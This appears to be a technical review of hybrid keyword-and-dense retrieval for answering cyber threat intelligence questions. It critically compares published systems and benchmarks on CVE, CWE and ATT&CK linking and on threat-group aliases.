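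The algorithm shows no step that shortens the merged list between RRF and the cross-encoder. If the cross-encoder rescores the entire list, the RRF order has no effect on the result, and a CVE record that RRF ranked low can still reach the top k. Whether it does depends on how highly the cross-encoder scores an exact match, since the algorithm gives no bonus for matching identifiers.

In the published system, both searches use only the analyst's question, and the system adds the tool output to the bundle afterward. Suppose an analyst asks "What does this program exploit?" about the invented sample that contains the string "CVE-2031-40817". The tools may extract the string, but the searches look for words such as "program" and "exploit", so they are unlikely to find record A. Extracting identifiers from the tool output and searching for each one would fix this.

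Sample evidence does not have to compete with external knowledge for a place in the top k, which is sensible because the two are not interchangeable. But the last two steps, deduplication and confidence filtering, apply to both. If an internet address appears in both the sample and a vendor report, removing one as a duplicate could delete the only evidence that the sample contains it. A confidence filter might also remove an address that appears only once in the code, even though it may be the most important indicator in the file. It would be safer to label each item with its source and filter only the external knowledge. The system also checks identifiers in the model's finished answer, but this cannot restore evidence that the model never received.

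### MITRE-SAGE: choosing the search to suit the question

Another approach is to use hybrid retrieval only for questions that need it. *MITRE-SAGE* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the MITRE catalogues and the US vulnerability database. A language model, called the orchestrator, splits up each question and passes the parts to separate search agents. One agent searches text, one queries a graph of the official links between records, and one searches the web.

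The text agent uses BM25 alone when a question gives an identifier and asks about its details, as in "What is CVE-2031-40817?" When a question describes something and asks which entry it is, like the question about writing code into another program, the agent takes the top 50 results each from BM25 and dense retrieval, merges them with RRF and keeps ten. Using BM25 alone for the CVE question means that an exact match can't be ranked below other records because they appear in both lists, but the search still depends on the tokeniser keeping the number whole.

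Habibzadeh and colleagues compared MITRE-SAGE with a simpler system that always used hybrid retrieval, on 500 questions of each type. On questions about the details of a named entry, MITRE-SAGE scored 0.532 for answer correctness and the simpler system scored 0.331. On questions that asked which entry fitted a description, the simpler system did better, with 94.7% correct against 85.2% for MITRE-SAGE.

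This pattern is consistent with BM25 alone being better for identifiers, but the test doesn't isolate that choice because MITRE-SAGE also had the graph, web search and agents that summarise the results. The simpler system used a larger language model and kept twice as many search results, which may explain its lead on descriptions. The answers to the description questions may also have been unusually easy to find, because GPT-4.1 wrote those questions from the catalogue entries.

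Choosing one method per question works less well when a question needs both, as when an analyst names a CVE number and also describes a behaviour whose technique number they don't know. MITRE-SAGE's orchestrator can call each search agent only once per question, so the text agent has to treat the request as one type or the other, although the graph may supply some of the missing information. *CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by giving the model separate tools for looking up a known identifier and for searching by description. The model can look up the CVE record, read it, and then run a hybrid search for the behaviour.

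## How much does combining them improve the answers?

Merging two searches and reranking the results can get the right record into the prompt more often. That doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the model may use the record incorrectly or may have answered correctly without it. In published experiments on security questions, exact matching of CVE numbers produced the clearest gain in correct answers, and the evidence for the rest of hybrid retrieval is weaker.

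### True-or-false questions about vulnerabilities

Borah and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, 466 statements about vulnerabilities and asked whether each was true or false. The statements come from SECURE, a set of security tests for language models. The prompt also allowed the answer X, for "don't know". With retrieval, the system searched CVE records, mainly from 2024, and by default gave the model the top three passages. The results are averages over ten runs:

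| What the model received | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 466 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 59.2% | 276 |
| Passages from dense retrieval | 57.6% | about 268 |
| Passages from hybrid retrieval | 62.5% | about 291 |
| Passages from hybrid retrieval with CVE matching | 72.7% | about 339 |
| Hand-curated context | 82.8% | about 386 |

Without retrieval, the model answered "false" to all 466 statements and never chose X. Its answers were all unsupported, and it scored 59.2% only because 276 of the statements were false.

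This makes 59.2% a poor baseline. Borah and colleagues suggest that dense retrieval scored lower because it brought in noisy or misleading passages. But a model can become more useful even as its score falls. If the model with dense retrieval classified 60% of the true statements and 56% of the false ones correctly, its accuracy would be 57.6%, but it would identify some true statements, which a model that always answers "false" never does. The published results don't separate true statements from false ones, so they don't show whether dense retrieval did any harm.

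Adding BM25 to dense retrieval raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or about 23 more correct answers. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, raised it by almost as much. With hybrid retrieval, accuracy was 67.3% at a temperature of 0.01, 62.5% at 0.7 and 57.1% at 1.0, which is worse than always answering "false".

CVE matching had a larger and steadier effect, with gains of 9.0 to 10.2 points at all three temperatures. However, the team added it only to the hybrid system. They didn't test BM25 alone, or dense retrieval with CVE matching, so it is unclear how much BM25 still contributed once the system matched CVE numbers. When a statement names its CVE, a direct lookup might have worked just as well.

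The model got about 127 statements wrong with the best automatic system and about 80 wrong with hand-curated context, so better retrieval might have removed only about 47 errors. The rest would come from how the model read the evidence or from mistakes in the answer key.

### An error that may have been a correct answer

Borah and colleagues print one of the remaining errors in full. The model answered "false" to the statement that CVE-2024-5022 affects Mozilla Firefox for iOS below version 126, and the team counts this answer as wrong.

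The first of the three retrieved passages came from the right record. It described a flaw in Focus for iOS below version 126 that could help an attacker disguise a website's address. The other two passages were about unrelated flaws, one that let attackers read a server's local files and one that left some of a web tool's files open to the public.

Borah and colleagues offer two explanations for the error. The passage runs its sentences together, which makes it hard to parse, and the word "Focus" may have led the model to treat the product as unrelated to Firefox. But Focus and Firefox for iOS are separate products. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-5022* (2024), describes the flaw as affecting Focus for iOS, and the affected-product field in GCVE's *CVE-2024-5022*, a copy in another public database, lists the same product. Mozilla (2024) publishes security advisories under the Focus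 name, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-23108* lists a different flaw under Firefox for iOS. When Borah and colleagues quote the passage as proof that the statement is true, they replace "Focus for" with an ellipsis.

The confusion is understandable because Mozilla's own report on the flaw, *Bug 1874560*, links to a fix in the firefox-ios code repository and gives the version as "Firefox 126", although the tester confirmed the fix in Focus. But the retrieved record doesn't support the claim about Firefox, so "false" was a reasonable answer, unlike "true".

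In this case, retrieval succeeded and the model probably read the passage correctly, but the score still went down. One example can't show how often that happened. But if the answer key has many such mistakes, the test penalises models for the attention to product names that an analyst needs.

### Multiple-choice questions about weaknesses

The same team asked 103 four-option questions about CWE weakness types. Llama-3-8B answered 88 correctly without retrieval (85.4%), 89 with dense retrieval (86.4%) and 95 with hybrid retrieval (92.2%). Random guessing would get about 26 right. Borah and colleagues suggest the model had already learned much of the CWE catalogue in training, which is plausible because weakness types change far less than the list of vulnerabilities.

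This test isolates the effect of hybrid retrieval better because the team left out CVE matching. They attribute the gain to the CWE documents, whose full sentences and added context give BM25 more to match than the terse CVE records do.

However, the gain over dense retrieval is only six questions. Every run gave the same score, so the result is repeatable on these 103 questions, but another set might give a different gain. Changing the encoder alone could lower the score by up to four questions, more than half of the hybrid system's lead over no retrieval.

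### Finding the right record among 340,536

Ampel and Samtani measured only the search. No language model answered anything in their test. Over 1,990 queries, each with one matching CVE description, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Right record first | Right record in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.636 | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| mpnet (dense) | 0.682 | 62.6% | 79.2% |
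| MiniLM (dense) | 0.709 | 65.5% | 80.9% |
| E5 (dense) | 0.710 | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| BGE (dense) | 0.714 | 65.3% | 82.3% |
| Hybrid of BM25 and mpnet | 0.711 | 67.9% | 76.8% |

Every dense model beat BM25, and the hybrid roughly tied with the best of them, BGE, whose lead of 0.003 is well within the margin of error. But the hybrid used mpnet, the weakest of the four encoders, and improved on it by 0.029. A hybrid of BM25 with BGE or E5 might have scored higher, but Ampel and Samtani did not test one.

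Their hybrid also reorders a single list instead of merging two separate ones. BM25 first picks 100 candidates, and a weighted sum of the dense score (0.7) and the BM25 score (0.3) then reorders them. A record outside BM25's top 100 can never appear, even if mpnet would have ranked it first. This probably explains why the hybrid put the right record first most often but had it in the top ten less often than any dense model. This hybrid would be the best choice in the table for a system that passes a single record to the language model, but BGE or E5 would be better for one that passes ten.

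### Did the indexed descriptions contain their CVE numbers?

Removing CVE numbers from the queries barely changed these scores, which seems to conflict with the ten-point gain that Borah and colleagues got from matching them. One reason is that copied wording can identify a record without its number. Another is probably that the indexed text didn't contain the numbers.

CVE records store the CVE number separately from the description. In NIST's *CVE-2026-66007 Detail* (2026), for example, the number appears on the page but not in the description. The dataset that Ampel and Samtani released also has one field for the text and another for the CVE number.

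The scores fit this explanation too. If the index had contained the numbers, removing them from the queries should have lowered BM25's score noticeably, but it only fell from 0.636 to 0.635. All four dense models scored slightly higher without the numbers, as expected if the digits matched nothing and only added noise.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Ampel and Samtani never state exactly what text they indexed. One of their tables marks every row from the US database as containing an explicit CVE identifier, though this may refer to the separate field. Their BM25 split text only at spaces, so a CVE number with a comma attached would not have matched. The test therefore shows how well these methods match descriptions to descriptions, but provides little evidence of how useful a CVE number is when the index contains it.

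### Copied wording and harder queries

The 918 queries that share long stretches of text with the right description gave very different results from the other 1,072:

| Method | 918 queries with shared wording | 1,072 other queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.942 | 0.373 |
| mpnet | 0.899 | 0.497 |
| Hybrid of BM25 and mpnet | 0.981 | 0.480 |
| BGE | 0.916 | 0.541 |
| E5 | 0.899 | 0.548 |

All of the hybrid's advantage over mpnet came from the queries with shared wording. On the other queries, it did slightly worse than mpnet alone and clearly worse than E5. In another check, Ampel and Samtani removed every run of 30 or more characters that a query shared with the correct description, and BM25's overall score fell from 0.636 to 0.321.

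The source of the query mattered for the same reason. On the 1,036 queries from GitHub's security advisories, the hybrid scored 0.950. On the 429 queries from ExploitDB, an archive of attack code, BM25 scored 0.134, the hybrid 0.289 and BGE 0.463. An analyst's own description of what a program does is more like the ExploitDB queries, so a hybrid that depends on BM25 to choose the candidates is risky for malware questions.

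Informal text was harder still. The team took 1,964 hacker forum posts that cited a CVE, hid the CVE number and searched for the matching record. The best method, BGE, scored 0.078. About 30% of the posts were largely in Cyrillic script, which accounts for some of the difficulty.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Ampel and Samtani linked queries to CVE records automatically. Two annotators, who rarely disagreed, checked a sample of 240 links and judged 79.5% correct. All the sampled links from GitHub's advisories were correct, but only 20% of those from the source ZeroScience were. Yet the hybrid scored 0.683 on the 102 ZeroScience queries, its second-best result for any source. If the sample is representative, much of that score came from retrieving records that were wrongly labeled as matches. The comparison on copied advisories is therefore more trustworthy than the one on harder sources,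 although the harder sources matter more to an analyst.

### RAGIntel: hybrid search and reranking over ATT&CK

Alhuzali (2025), in *LLM-powered threat intelligence*, tested a more complete system on answers as well as retrieval. RAGIntel answers questions about attacks from MITRE's ATT&CK pages, which cover techniques, tactics, defences, attacker groups, their software and their campaigns. It works in four steps:

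1. It cuts each page into chunks of 2,000 characters and cuts those into pieces of 500, keeping a link between each piece and its larger chunk.
2. For each question, it runs BM25 and dense retrieval, merges the results and removes duplicates, which leaves a list of ten.
3. A reranker reorders the ten, and the system keeps the top three.
4. The language model receives the question with those three passages.

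The test had 339 questions. In 60, the model had to list the ATT&CK techniques in an attack description. In 50, it had to name the group or malware behind an attack from a report with the names blanked out. The remaining 229 were short descriptions, each matching one technique. Alhuzali ran them on four models, all now old, and compared RAGIntel's factual correctness with the F1 of each model alone:

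| Model | 60 attack descriptions: alone / RAGIntel | 50 blanked reports: alone / RAGIntel | 229 short descriptions: alone / RAGIntel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.474 / 0.150 | 0.210 / 0.037 | 0.339 / 0.115 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.217 / 0.153 | 0.208 / 0.057 | 0.226 / 0.186 |
| BART | 0.144 / 0.063 | 0.049 / 0.000 | 0.095 / 0.023 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.119 / 0.005 | 0.140 / 0.094 | 0.061 / 0.017 |

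RAGIntel scored lower than the models alone in all twelve comparisons. Alhuzali nevertheless describes its performance as comparable, which these numbers don't support.

These scores don't prove that retrieval made the answers worse either. Factual correctness is an F1 score over the claims in an answer, and many of the reference answers were only lists of technique numbers. A model that gave the right number and then explained it lost points for every sentence of explanation. Alhuzali attributes the low scores partly to this. If the scores for the models without retrieval counted only technique numbers, the two scores in each pair in the table measure different things.

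One printed example shows how unreliable the scoring could be. The question described attacks on Israeli organisations, and the reference answer was the Iranian group OilRig. Both GPT models answered APT34, another name for OilRig, and GPT-4o mini gave both names, but each model scored zero for factual correctness. The faithfulness score is meant to measure how well the retrieved passages support an answer. BART, which just copied out the passages, scored 0.776, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.188.

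All three retrieved passages were poor evidence because they were fragments of reference lists from the bottom of ATT&CK pages. They probably ranked highly because they contained titles such as one about attacks by "APT34, a Suspected Iranian Threat Group", but they contained nothing about the tools in the question. Removing the reference lists before indexing would have been an easy improvement.

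Higher retrieval scores didn't lead to better answers across the three sets of questions. Context precision, which is higher when relevant passages are ranked first, was 0.790 on the 60 attack descriptions, 0.340 on the short ones and 0.091 on the blanked reports. Yet GPT-3.5's score fell furthest below its standalone result on the 60 descriptions. Alhuzali did not test the system without BM25, without dense retrieval or without the reranker, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

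The reviewers raised some of these problems. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one objected that the first version used only 110 queries from a single benchmark and had no real-world validation, and asked for a more careful comparison with the models alone. The other couldn't open the published code, and asked for the running time and a discussion of attackers who plant false information in the knowledge base.

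Alhuzali then added the 229 short descriptions, reported a total running time of about six hours, and acknowledged that RAGIntel doesn't consistently score higher than the models alone. The journal accepted the paper in October 2025. The added descriptions make the test larger but not more realistic, because they come from a dataset with no record of how it was collected or verified.

### Separating better retrieval from better answers

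A simple formula separates what the search contributes from what the model contributes:

accuracy = h · a + (1 − h) · m

Here h is the share of questions for which the prompt contains the right record, a is the model's accuracy on those questions, and m is its accuracy on the rest. Hybrid retrieval can raise h, but whether this improves the answers depends on the gap between a and m.

For the true-or-false questions, the results with hand-curated context suggest that the model is about 82.8% accurate when it has the right record. Borah and colleagues don't report how often retrieval supplies that record or how accurate the model is without it. If accuracy without it were 55%, their accuracy figures would imply that the right record reached the model for about 9% of questions with dense retrieval, 27% with hybrid retrieval and 64% with CVE matching. These are rough estimates, because a badly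 formatted passage alongside two irrelevant ones helps less than curated text. But they show how tripling the share of questions that get the right record, from 9% to 27%, can add only five points of accuracy.

On the weakness questions, the model scored 85.4% without retrieval, so even perfect search and perfect use of the results could have added only 14.6 points. Current models can answer far more from memory than Llama-3-8B, so retrieval helps them less on old, well-known material. For records newer than its training data, a stronger model raises a because it uses the evidence better, but m stays low, so each extra record the search finds improves accuracy more.

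Adding BM25 to dense retrieval therefore helps most when the indexed text contains the identifiers or exact phrases that analysts search for, and when the language model can't answer correctly without retrieval. When the question and the record describe the same thing in different words, a good dense model alone may do better than the combination. Neither search method follows the official links between catalogues, and CTIConnect's questions draw on those links.

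A developer can measure all three quantities with little extra work. They can log whether the search retrieved the right record for each question, which gives h, and then compute accuracy separately for the questions where it did and didn't, which gives a and m. Running the same questions again, once with the right record supplied and once with no retrieval, shows how much a better search could still improve accuracy.

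## What happens when sources use different names and vocabularies?

Both keyword search and dense retrieval look for text that resembles the question, but in threat analysis the right evidence may not resemble it. A vendor report and a catalogue can describe the same behaviour in different terms, and security companies often use different names for the same group of attackers. Some answers are recorded as links between two catalogue entries, so they don't appear in any similar text.

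### Different words for the same behaviour

*MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a Trend Micro report on njRAT, a remote-control program that spreads like a worm. The report states that the malware "installs a hidden copy of itself on any removable drive". A language model without retrieval correctly matched this to the ATT&CK technique T1091, Replication Through Removable Media. The report also mentions that the malware contacts its server over port 1177, but the model failed to match this to T1571, Non-Standard Port. To make that match, a reader has to recognise the connection as the attacker's control channel and know that such traffic normally uses other ports.

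The catalogues also name their entries differently. CWE names tend to start with words like "Improper" or "Missing", while ATT&CK names are phrases like "Process Injection". A description written for one catalogue can therefore be a poor query for another.

### Several names for one group

Different vendors call the same Russian state-sponsored group APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium. A search for "Cozy Bear" can miss a report that uses only "Nobelium", because the names share no words and an encoder can connect them only if it was trained on text that links them.

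According to *Patchwork Security* (Ethembabaoglu, 2026), the names differ because each vendor sees attacks on its own customers, groups the ones that look related, and names the group, often before it knows who is responsible. After the 2020 attack through SolarWinds software, Microsoft called the attackers Nobelium and Mandiant called them UNC2452. Mandiant uses the prefix UNC for activity that it has not yet attributed to a known group. Sources now list UNC2452 as an alias of APT29, but the early reports still contain the temporary name.

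Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, collected 3,287 names of attacker groups and connected any two that a source listed as aliases. Of the resulting 977 clusters, 62% contained a single name and only 2% contained 15 or more. The groups with the most names were generally those with the most published reports, so an analyst is likely to run into them often. Some names differ only in spelling. Removing spaces and hyphens makes "APT 32" and "APT-32" match, but it doesn't correct misspellings such as "Kimsuki" for Kimsuky.

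### Answers that are recorded links

The US vulnerability database links CVE-2024-38313 to CWE-451, the weakness in which a user interface misrepresents important information. An analyst who wants the official weakness type needs that link, because a text search returns weaknesses whose descriptions resemble the vulnerability's and may not list the official one first.

*Hierarchical Retrieval Augmented Generation for Adversarial Technique Annotation in Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) criticises TechniqueRAG, a leading system, for indexing all ATT&CK techniques as one flat list, which discards the recorded links between techniques and sub-techniques.

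### The CTIConnect benchmark

Cheng and colleagues built CTIConnect to measure these problems. It has 1,860 questions in nine tasks of three types:

- **Linking.** The question describes an entry in one catalogue without giving its number, and the model has to name the linked entry in another. The answer key comes from the official links.
- **Attribution.** The model reads a passage from a threat report and identifies the ATT&CK techniques or CWE weaknesses in it.
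- **Synthesis.** The model combines several vendors' reports about the same campaign, attacker or malware family.

The team tested ten models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5, on 691 of the questions. The models answered closed-book, then with plain dense retrieval, which used the question as the query, and then with a retrieval method designed for the type of task. The table gives averages over the ten models. The linking and attribution scores are F1. For synthesis, GPT-4 compared the claims in each answer with a reference answer, and there was no closed-book test.

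| Task | Closed-book | Plain dense retrieval | Task-specific retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking: vulnerability to weakness | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Linking: weakness to an example vulnerability | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Linking: attack pattern to ATT&CK technique | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Linking: weakness to attack pattern | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Attribution: report passage to ATT&CK techniques | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
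| Attribution: report passage to weaknesses | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Synthesis: campaign timeline | – | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Synthesis: attacker profile | – | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Synthesis: history of a malware family | – | 0.35 | 0.39 |

With plain dense retrieval, the right evidence had an average rank of 4.2 for linking, 6.5 for attribution and 9.2 for synthesis. Many systems pass only the top five results to the model, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that they tend to miss the evidence for attribution and synthesis. The averages may exaggerate the problem. In a separate test with GPT-4o, plain retrieval found the right evidence for 79% of attribution questions and 73% of synthesis questions, so a minority of very low rankings probably made the averages worse.

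### How the task-specific methods work

For linking, the model rewrites the description before the search:

1. It picks out the type of flaw, how the flaw works and what effect it has.
2. It restates these as short phrases in the vocabulary of the target catalogue.
3. Dense retrieval uses the phrases as the query and returns the closest entries in that catalogue.
4. The model chooses its answer from those entries.

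For example, record A in the invented collection describes a flaw that "lets remote attackers run commands through the login form". The model might rewrite this as "improper neutralization of special elements in a command", which is close to the official name of CWE-77.

For attribution, the model also splits up the passage:

1. It divides the passage into single behaviours.
2. It restates each behaviour in the catalogue's vocabulary.
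3. Dense retrieval runs a separate search for each one.
4. The model combines the results into one answer.

Suppose the vendor report in record D also described the loader starting with Windows through a registry key. Separate searches for "process injection" and "registry run keys" could find both techniques, while a single vector for the passage would represent each one less distinctly.

For synthesis, the system searches by name:

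1. In advance, a language model extracts the names of attackers, malware, vulnerabilities and so on from each report.
2. The system replaces known aliases with one standard name, using a dictionary based on MITRE's list of groups.
3. When a question arrives, the system does the same with the report in the question.
4. BM25 ranks the stored reports by the standard names they share with that report.
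5. The answering model receives the top reports.

This is ordinary keyword search on names the system has already made consistent. Processing all 321 reports in the benchmark cost about $24 with GPT-4o and $1.40 with the smaller GPT-4o mini, which scored only 1.6 points lower on average.

One question concerned a 2023 Google report on the ransomware Magniber, whose operators were bypassing a Windows security warning. The search by name found a 2017 report on Magniber attacks in South Korea and a 2021 report on its use of a Windows printing flaw. Together, the three reports show that the family was active for six years and kept changing how it infected computers. Plain dense retrieval ranked the two older reports too low to be included.

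### How much did these methods help?

Cheng and colleagues also tried two general improvements with GPT-4o. One reranked the top 50 results with a cross-encoder. The other was iterative retrieval, in which the model reasons about what it has found and writes a new query, for up to three rounds.

| Retrieval method | Linking: right record found | Linking F1 | Attribution F1 | Synthesis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
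| Plain dense | 84.5% | 0.677 | 0.610 | 0.533 |
| Reranked | 86.2% | 0.708 | 0.623 | 0.542 |
| Iterative | 89.1% | 0.732 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| Task-specific | 98.5% | 0.977 | 0.655 | 0.573 |

On linking, reranking closed about 10% of the gap between plain and task-specific retrieval, and iterative retrieval closed about 18%. On attribution and synthesis, iterative retrieval closed about half. These results, from the paper's table, contradict the claim in its introduction that these general improvements recover at most 1–5% of the gap. The 1–5 figure seems to be the gain in percentage points over plain retrieval.

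Finding more of the right records accounts for less than half of the improvement on linking. Moving from iterative to task-specific retrieval raised the share of right records found by 9 points and F1 by 24 points. With plain retrieval, the right entry tends to rank below several similar ones, and GPT-4o often chose one of those. Rewriting the query moves the right entry up the list, which makes it easier for the model to pick out.

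An appendix that splits some of the questions by date reports plain dense retrieval scores of 0.97 to 1.00 on two of the linking tasks, vulnerability to weakness and weakness to vulnerability. In the main results, no model scored above 0.75 on either task with plain retrieval. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A later test by much of the same team reports a score of 0.699 for plain retrieval across the four linking tasks, which suggests that the main results are correct.

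### Why GPT-5 did worse with retrieval

When identifying ATT&CK techniques in report passages, GPT-5 scored 0.83 without retrieval but only 0.74 with plain dense retrieval. Four of the other nine models also did worse with retrieval. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answer. The model has to list technique numbers, so any irrelevant technique it takes from the search results becomes a wrong item on the list. If a passage has one right technique and the model lists it along with a wrong one, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67. GPT-5 had learned the catalogue well enough to do better without the search results.

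The same effect appears on a small scale in She and colleagues' example, an njRAT report that covers 21 techniques and sub-techniques. Without retrieval, the model named eight techniques, of which five were correct. With retrieved ATT&CK entries, it named fifteen, of which three were correct. She and colleagues explain that the entries define techniques but don't show that the malware used them, and that the model accepted plausible candidates on weak evidence.

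Splitting the passage into behaviours raised GPT-5's score to 0.90, so retrieval can help even a model that has already learned the catalogue. The method was less reliable for other models, and when the task was to identify weaknesses instead of techniques, five of the ten models scored lower with it than with plain retrieval. The model has to split and rewrite the passage, and a mistake there leads to a search for the wrong thing.

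MEVINCE, a system by She and colleagues, describes reports and techniques in the same terms. It breaks each behaviour into an action, an object, a goal and a mechanism. For example, a change to a registry Run key becomes "modify", "registry key", "persistence" and "registry-run-key startup". The system compares these labels with a profile of each technique, then checks that the report contains the evidence that the technique requires. On 610 full reports, its F1 was 0.310, 17.4% better than the best of 11 other methods. This score is much lower than the CTIConnect scores, probably because a full report contains many techniques and the evidence for one may be scattered across several sections. MEVINCE's list of candidates included the right techniques less than half the time.

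### CortexCTI: storing the links and names

CortexCTI, which shares several authors with CTIConnect, does more of this work before anyone asks a question. Cheng and colleagues put the four catalogues into a graph with 6,044 records and 7,097 links. A program adds a link only if a catalogue record declares it and the records at both ends exist. A model can follow links in either direction, such as from CVE-2024-38313 to CWE-451, or from CWE-451 back to the attack patterns that exploit it.

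The system handles vendor reports separately. It cuts them into passages of 200 to 900 characters and stores the position of each passage's first and last character in the original report. A program then checks that the stored text matches the original exactly, so an analyst can go straight from a claim to the text that supports it.

A language model extracts names from the passages, and the system keeps a name only if it appears word for word in the text. It merges two names into one entity if they share an identifier, match after spelling differences are removed, or are linked by an explicit phrase such as "also known as". If two names only might refer to the same entity, it keeps them separate. Building this from 321 reports and the catalogues cost $1.86.

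An exact position proves only that the report contains the words. The model that built the collection, gpt-5.4-mini, also matched passages to ATT&CK techniques, but only 61% of its matches were right. In more than half of the errors, it confused closely related techniques. In others, it treated advice to defenders as a description of an attack. The automatic checks don't catch these errors because the passage and the technique number both exist.

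When answering a question, the model works as an agent with seven tools, including ones for looking up records, searching for them, following a link, and reading a whole report. It also receives a playbook, a page of written instructions for the type of task. The main rule for linking is to find the source entry and follow its link rather than search the target catalogue directly.

### What did the tools and playbooks contribute?

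The team compared CortexCTI with an agent that had the same model and the same data, but as plain text files that it searched with shell commands. On the 691 CTIConnect questions, the average score with gpt-5.4 rose from 0.609 to 0.832:

| What gpt-5.4 received | Linking | Attribution | Synthesis | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files | 0.508 | 0.494 | 0.822 | 0.609 |
| Plain files and playbooks | 0.563 | 0.647 | 0.840 | 0.674 |
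| CortexCTI tools | 0.738 | 0.552 | 0.809 | 0.720 |
| CortexCTI tools and playbooks | 0.908 | 0.646 | 0.856 | 0.832 |

Tools alone added 0.111 and playbooks alone added 0.065, while the two together added 0.223. They reinforce each other mainly on linking, where the playbook contains the instruction to follow a link and the tools make it possible. In one example, both agents found the right CVE record. The agent with CortexCTI followed the recorded link to the right answer, CWE-290, while the agent with plain files kept searching, moved to an unrelated CVE and answered CWE-345. In 47% of its linking failures, the agent with plain files had retrieved the relevant record but not picked out the answer.

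On attribution, the playbooks did as well without the tools as with them. Some of their instructions fit the benchmark closely, such as the one that every technique question has exactly one right answer, which would be bad advice for a real report. On a sample of 150 questions, the instructions about the questions and the answer format accounted for about a third of the gain on attribution but very little of the overall gain. On 1,076 further questions that the team had not used for tuning, the overall score was 0.795, and the attribution score dropped to 0.540.

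All nine tasks improved with gpt-5.4. Across the four models that the team tested, 5 of the 36 combinations of model and task got worse:

- The history of a malware family got slightly worse for gpt-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Identifying weaknesses in reports fell from 0.701 to 0.545 for gpt-5.4-mini.
- Identifying ATT&CK techniques in reports fell from 0.599 to 0.543 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

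Even some of the improvements may not be real. A language model graded the synthesis answers, and its scores differed from those of human experts by 0.06 on average. The team says it does not treat smaller differences in synthesis scores as real, and all three of gpt-5.4's synthesis gains were below 0.06.

Removing the aliases and the index of passages by name lowered the synthesis score only slightly, from 0.855 to 0.845. One likely reason is that the questions can list the relevant reports and the playbook tells the agent to read all of them first, so the agent may not need aliases to find them. Alias resolution would probably help more when an analyst starts with one name and no list of reports, but this test doesn't measure that.

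### Would ordinary hybrid search have been enough?

The main comparisons in CTIConnect and CortexCTI do not answer this question. In CTIConnect, the plain, reranked and iterative methods all used dense retrieval without BM25. In the main CortexCTI test, the other agent had only text files.

In a smaller CortexCTI experiment on the sample of 150 questions, the team gave the agent with plain files two search tools, one of which ran a hybrid search of the catalogues with RRF. The agent's linking score rose only from 0.511 to 0.538. Adding tools to read full records and follow links raised it to 0.744. This is good evidence that links help an agent far more than better text search does when the answer is itself a link.

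This result is weaker evidence about hybrid retrieval in general. On the same 150 questions, plain dense retrieval without an agent scored 0.699 on linking, well above the agent with hybrid search. The agent decides when and what to search, and it had no playbook in this test, so it may have used the search tool badly. Nobody tested running hybrid search on every question and putting the results in the prompt.

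Following links may not be necessary for questions like these. CTIConnect's method for linking, which rewrites the query and uses no links, scored 0.926 on the sample, compared with 0.923 for CortexCTI. Over all nine tasks, CTIConnect's three methods together scored 0.823 and CortexCTI scored 0.836. CortexCTI's advantage is that one system handles every task and can show the recorded link behind an answer, which an analyst can check more easily than a similar description.

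The test also differs from an analyst's work in ways that affect this comparison. Its questions hide the identifiers, which removes the strongest reason to use BM25. An analyst who already has a CVE number can look up its record and follow the link without searching. But CortexCTI's graph contains only 3,011 CVE records, less than 1% of the number in Ampel and Samtani's search test, and finding the right record from a description would be harder in the full database.

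According to the playbook, about 9% of the CVE records in the graph have no link to a weakness, but a missing link doesn't mean that the vulnerability has no underlying weakness. Other links are ambiguous. When a question describes a weakness and asks for an example vulnerability, the playbook treats every linked CVE as a defensible answer, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. This probably explains why gpt-5.4 scored 0.76 on that task, its lowest score on linking.

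### When two names belong to different groups

Treating different groups as one can do more damage than missing an alias, because it attributes one group's malware, targets and methods to another. Even one wrong alias can have a large effect. If A is listed as an alias of B, and B as an alias of C, a program that automatically merges aliases will treat A and C as the same group.

Roa and colleagues found several errors in public sources that merged separate threat groups. APT28 and APT29 are separate Russian groups, but one source listed Grizzly Steppe as an alias of APT29. Grizzly Steppe was the US government's name for an operation that involved both groups, so the alias merged them. Two unrelated campaigns were also both named Operation Daybreak. The source included a note warning readers not to confuse them, but the alias list built from that source combined the two, which merged the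 groups DarkHotel and APT37.

The largest cluster had more than 500 names. A single link connected 114 names around the North Korean group Lazarus with 400 others, many of which refer to groups associated with China. Removing that link cut the number of implied alias pairs from 131,841 to 86,241. Roa and colleagues suggest looking for links like this one, whose removal splits a cluster in two, and checking them by hand. The method can't find every mistake. Several groups share the malware Winnti, and many sources connect them all to the name "Winnti Group", so removing any one link wouldn't split that cluster.

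CortexCTI reduces this risk by instructing its model that sharing a country, a sponsor or a set of tools does not make two groups the same, and that two names listed in the same sentence usually refer to different groups. Shared behaviour is also weak evidence. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) points out that a behaviour that seems unique to one group may turn up in another as more reports appear. CortexCTI's team checked its entities against 50 sets of reports that experts had grouped by subject. On average, the best-matching entity contained 90% of the reports in a set, and 93% of the entity's reports belonged to the set. CortexCTI reproduced 27 of the sets exactly.

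Vendors would still disagree even with a perfect list of aliases. Ethembabaoglu compared 13.5 million indicators from seven commercial vendors, after matching their names for groups. Only 1% came from more than one vendor. For those, the vendors agreed only moderately on which group was responsible, though they usually agreed on the country. The public lists of aliases also cannot be checked against a definitive record, because the evidence behind each name is private.

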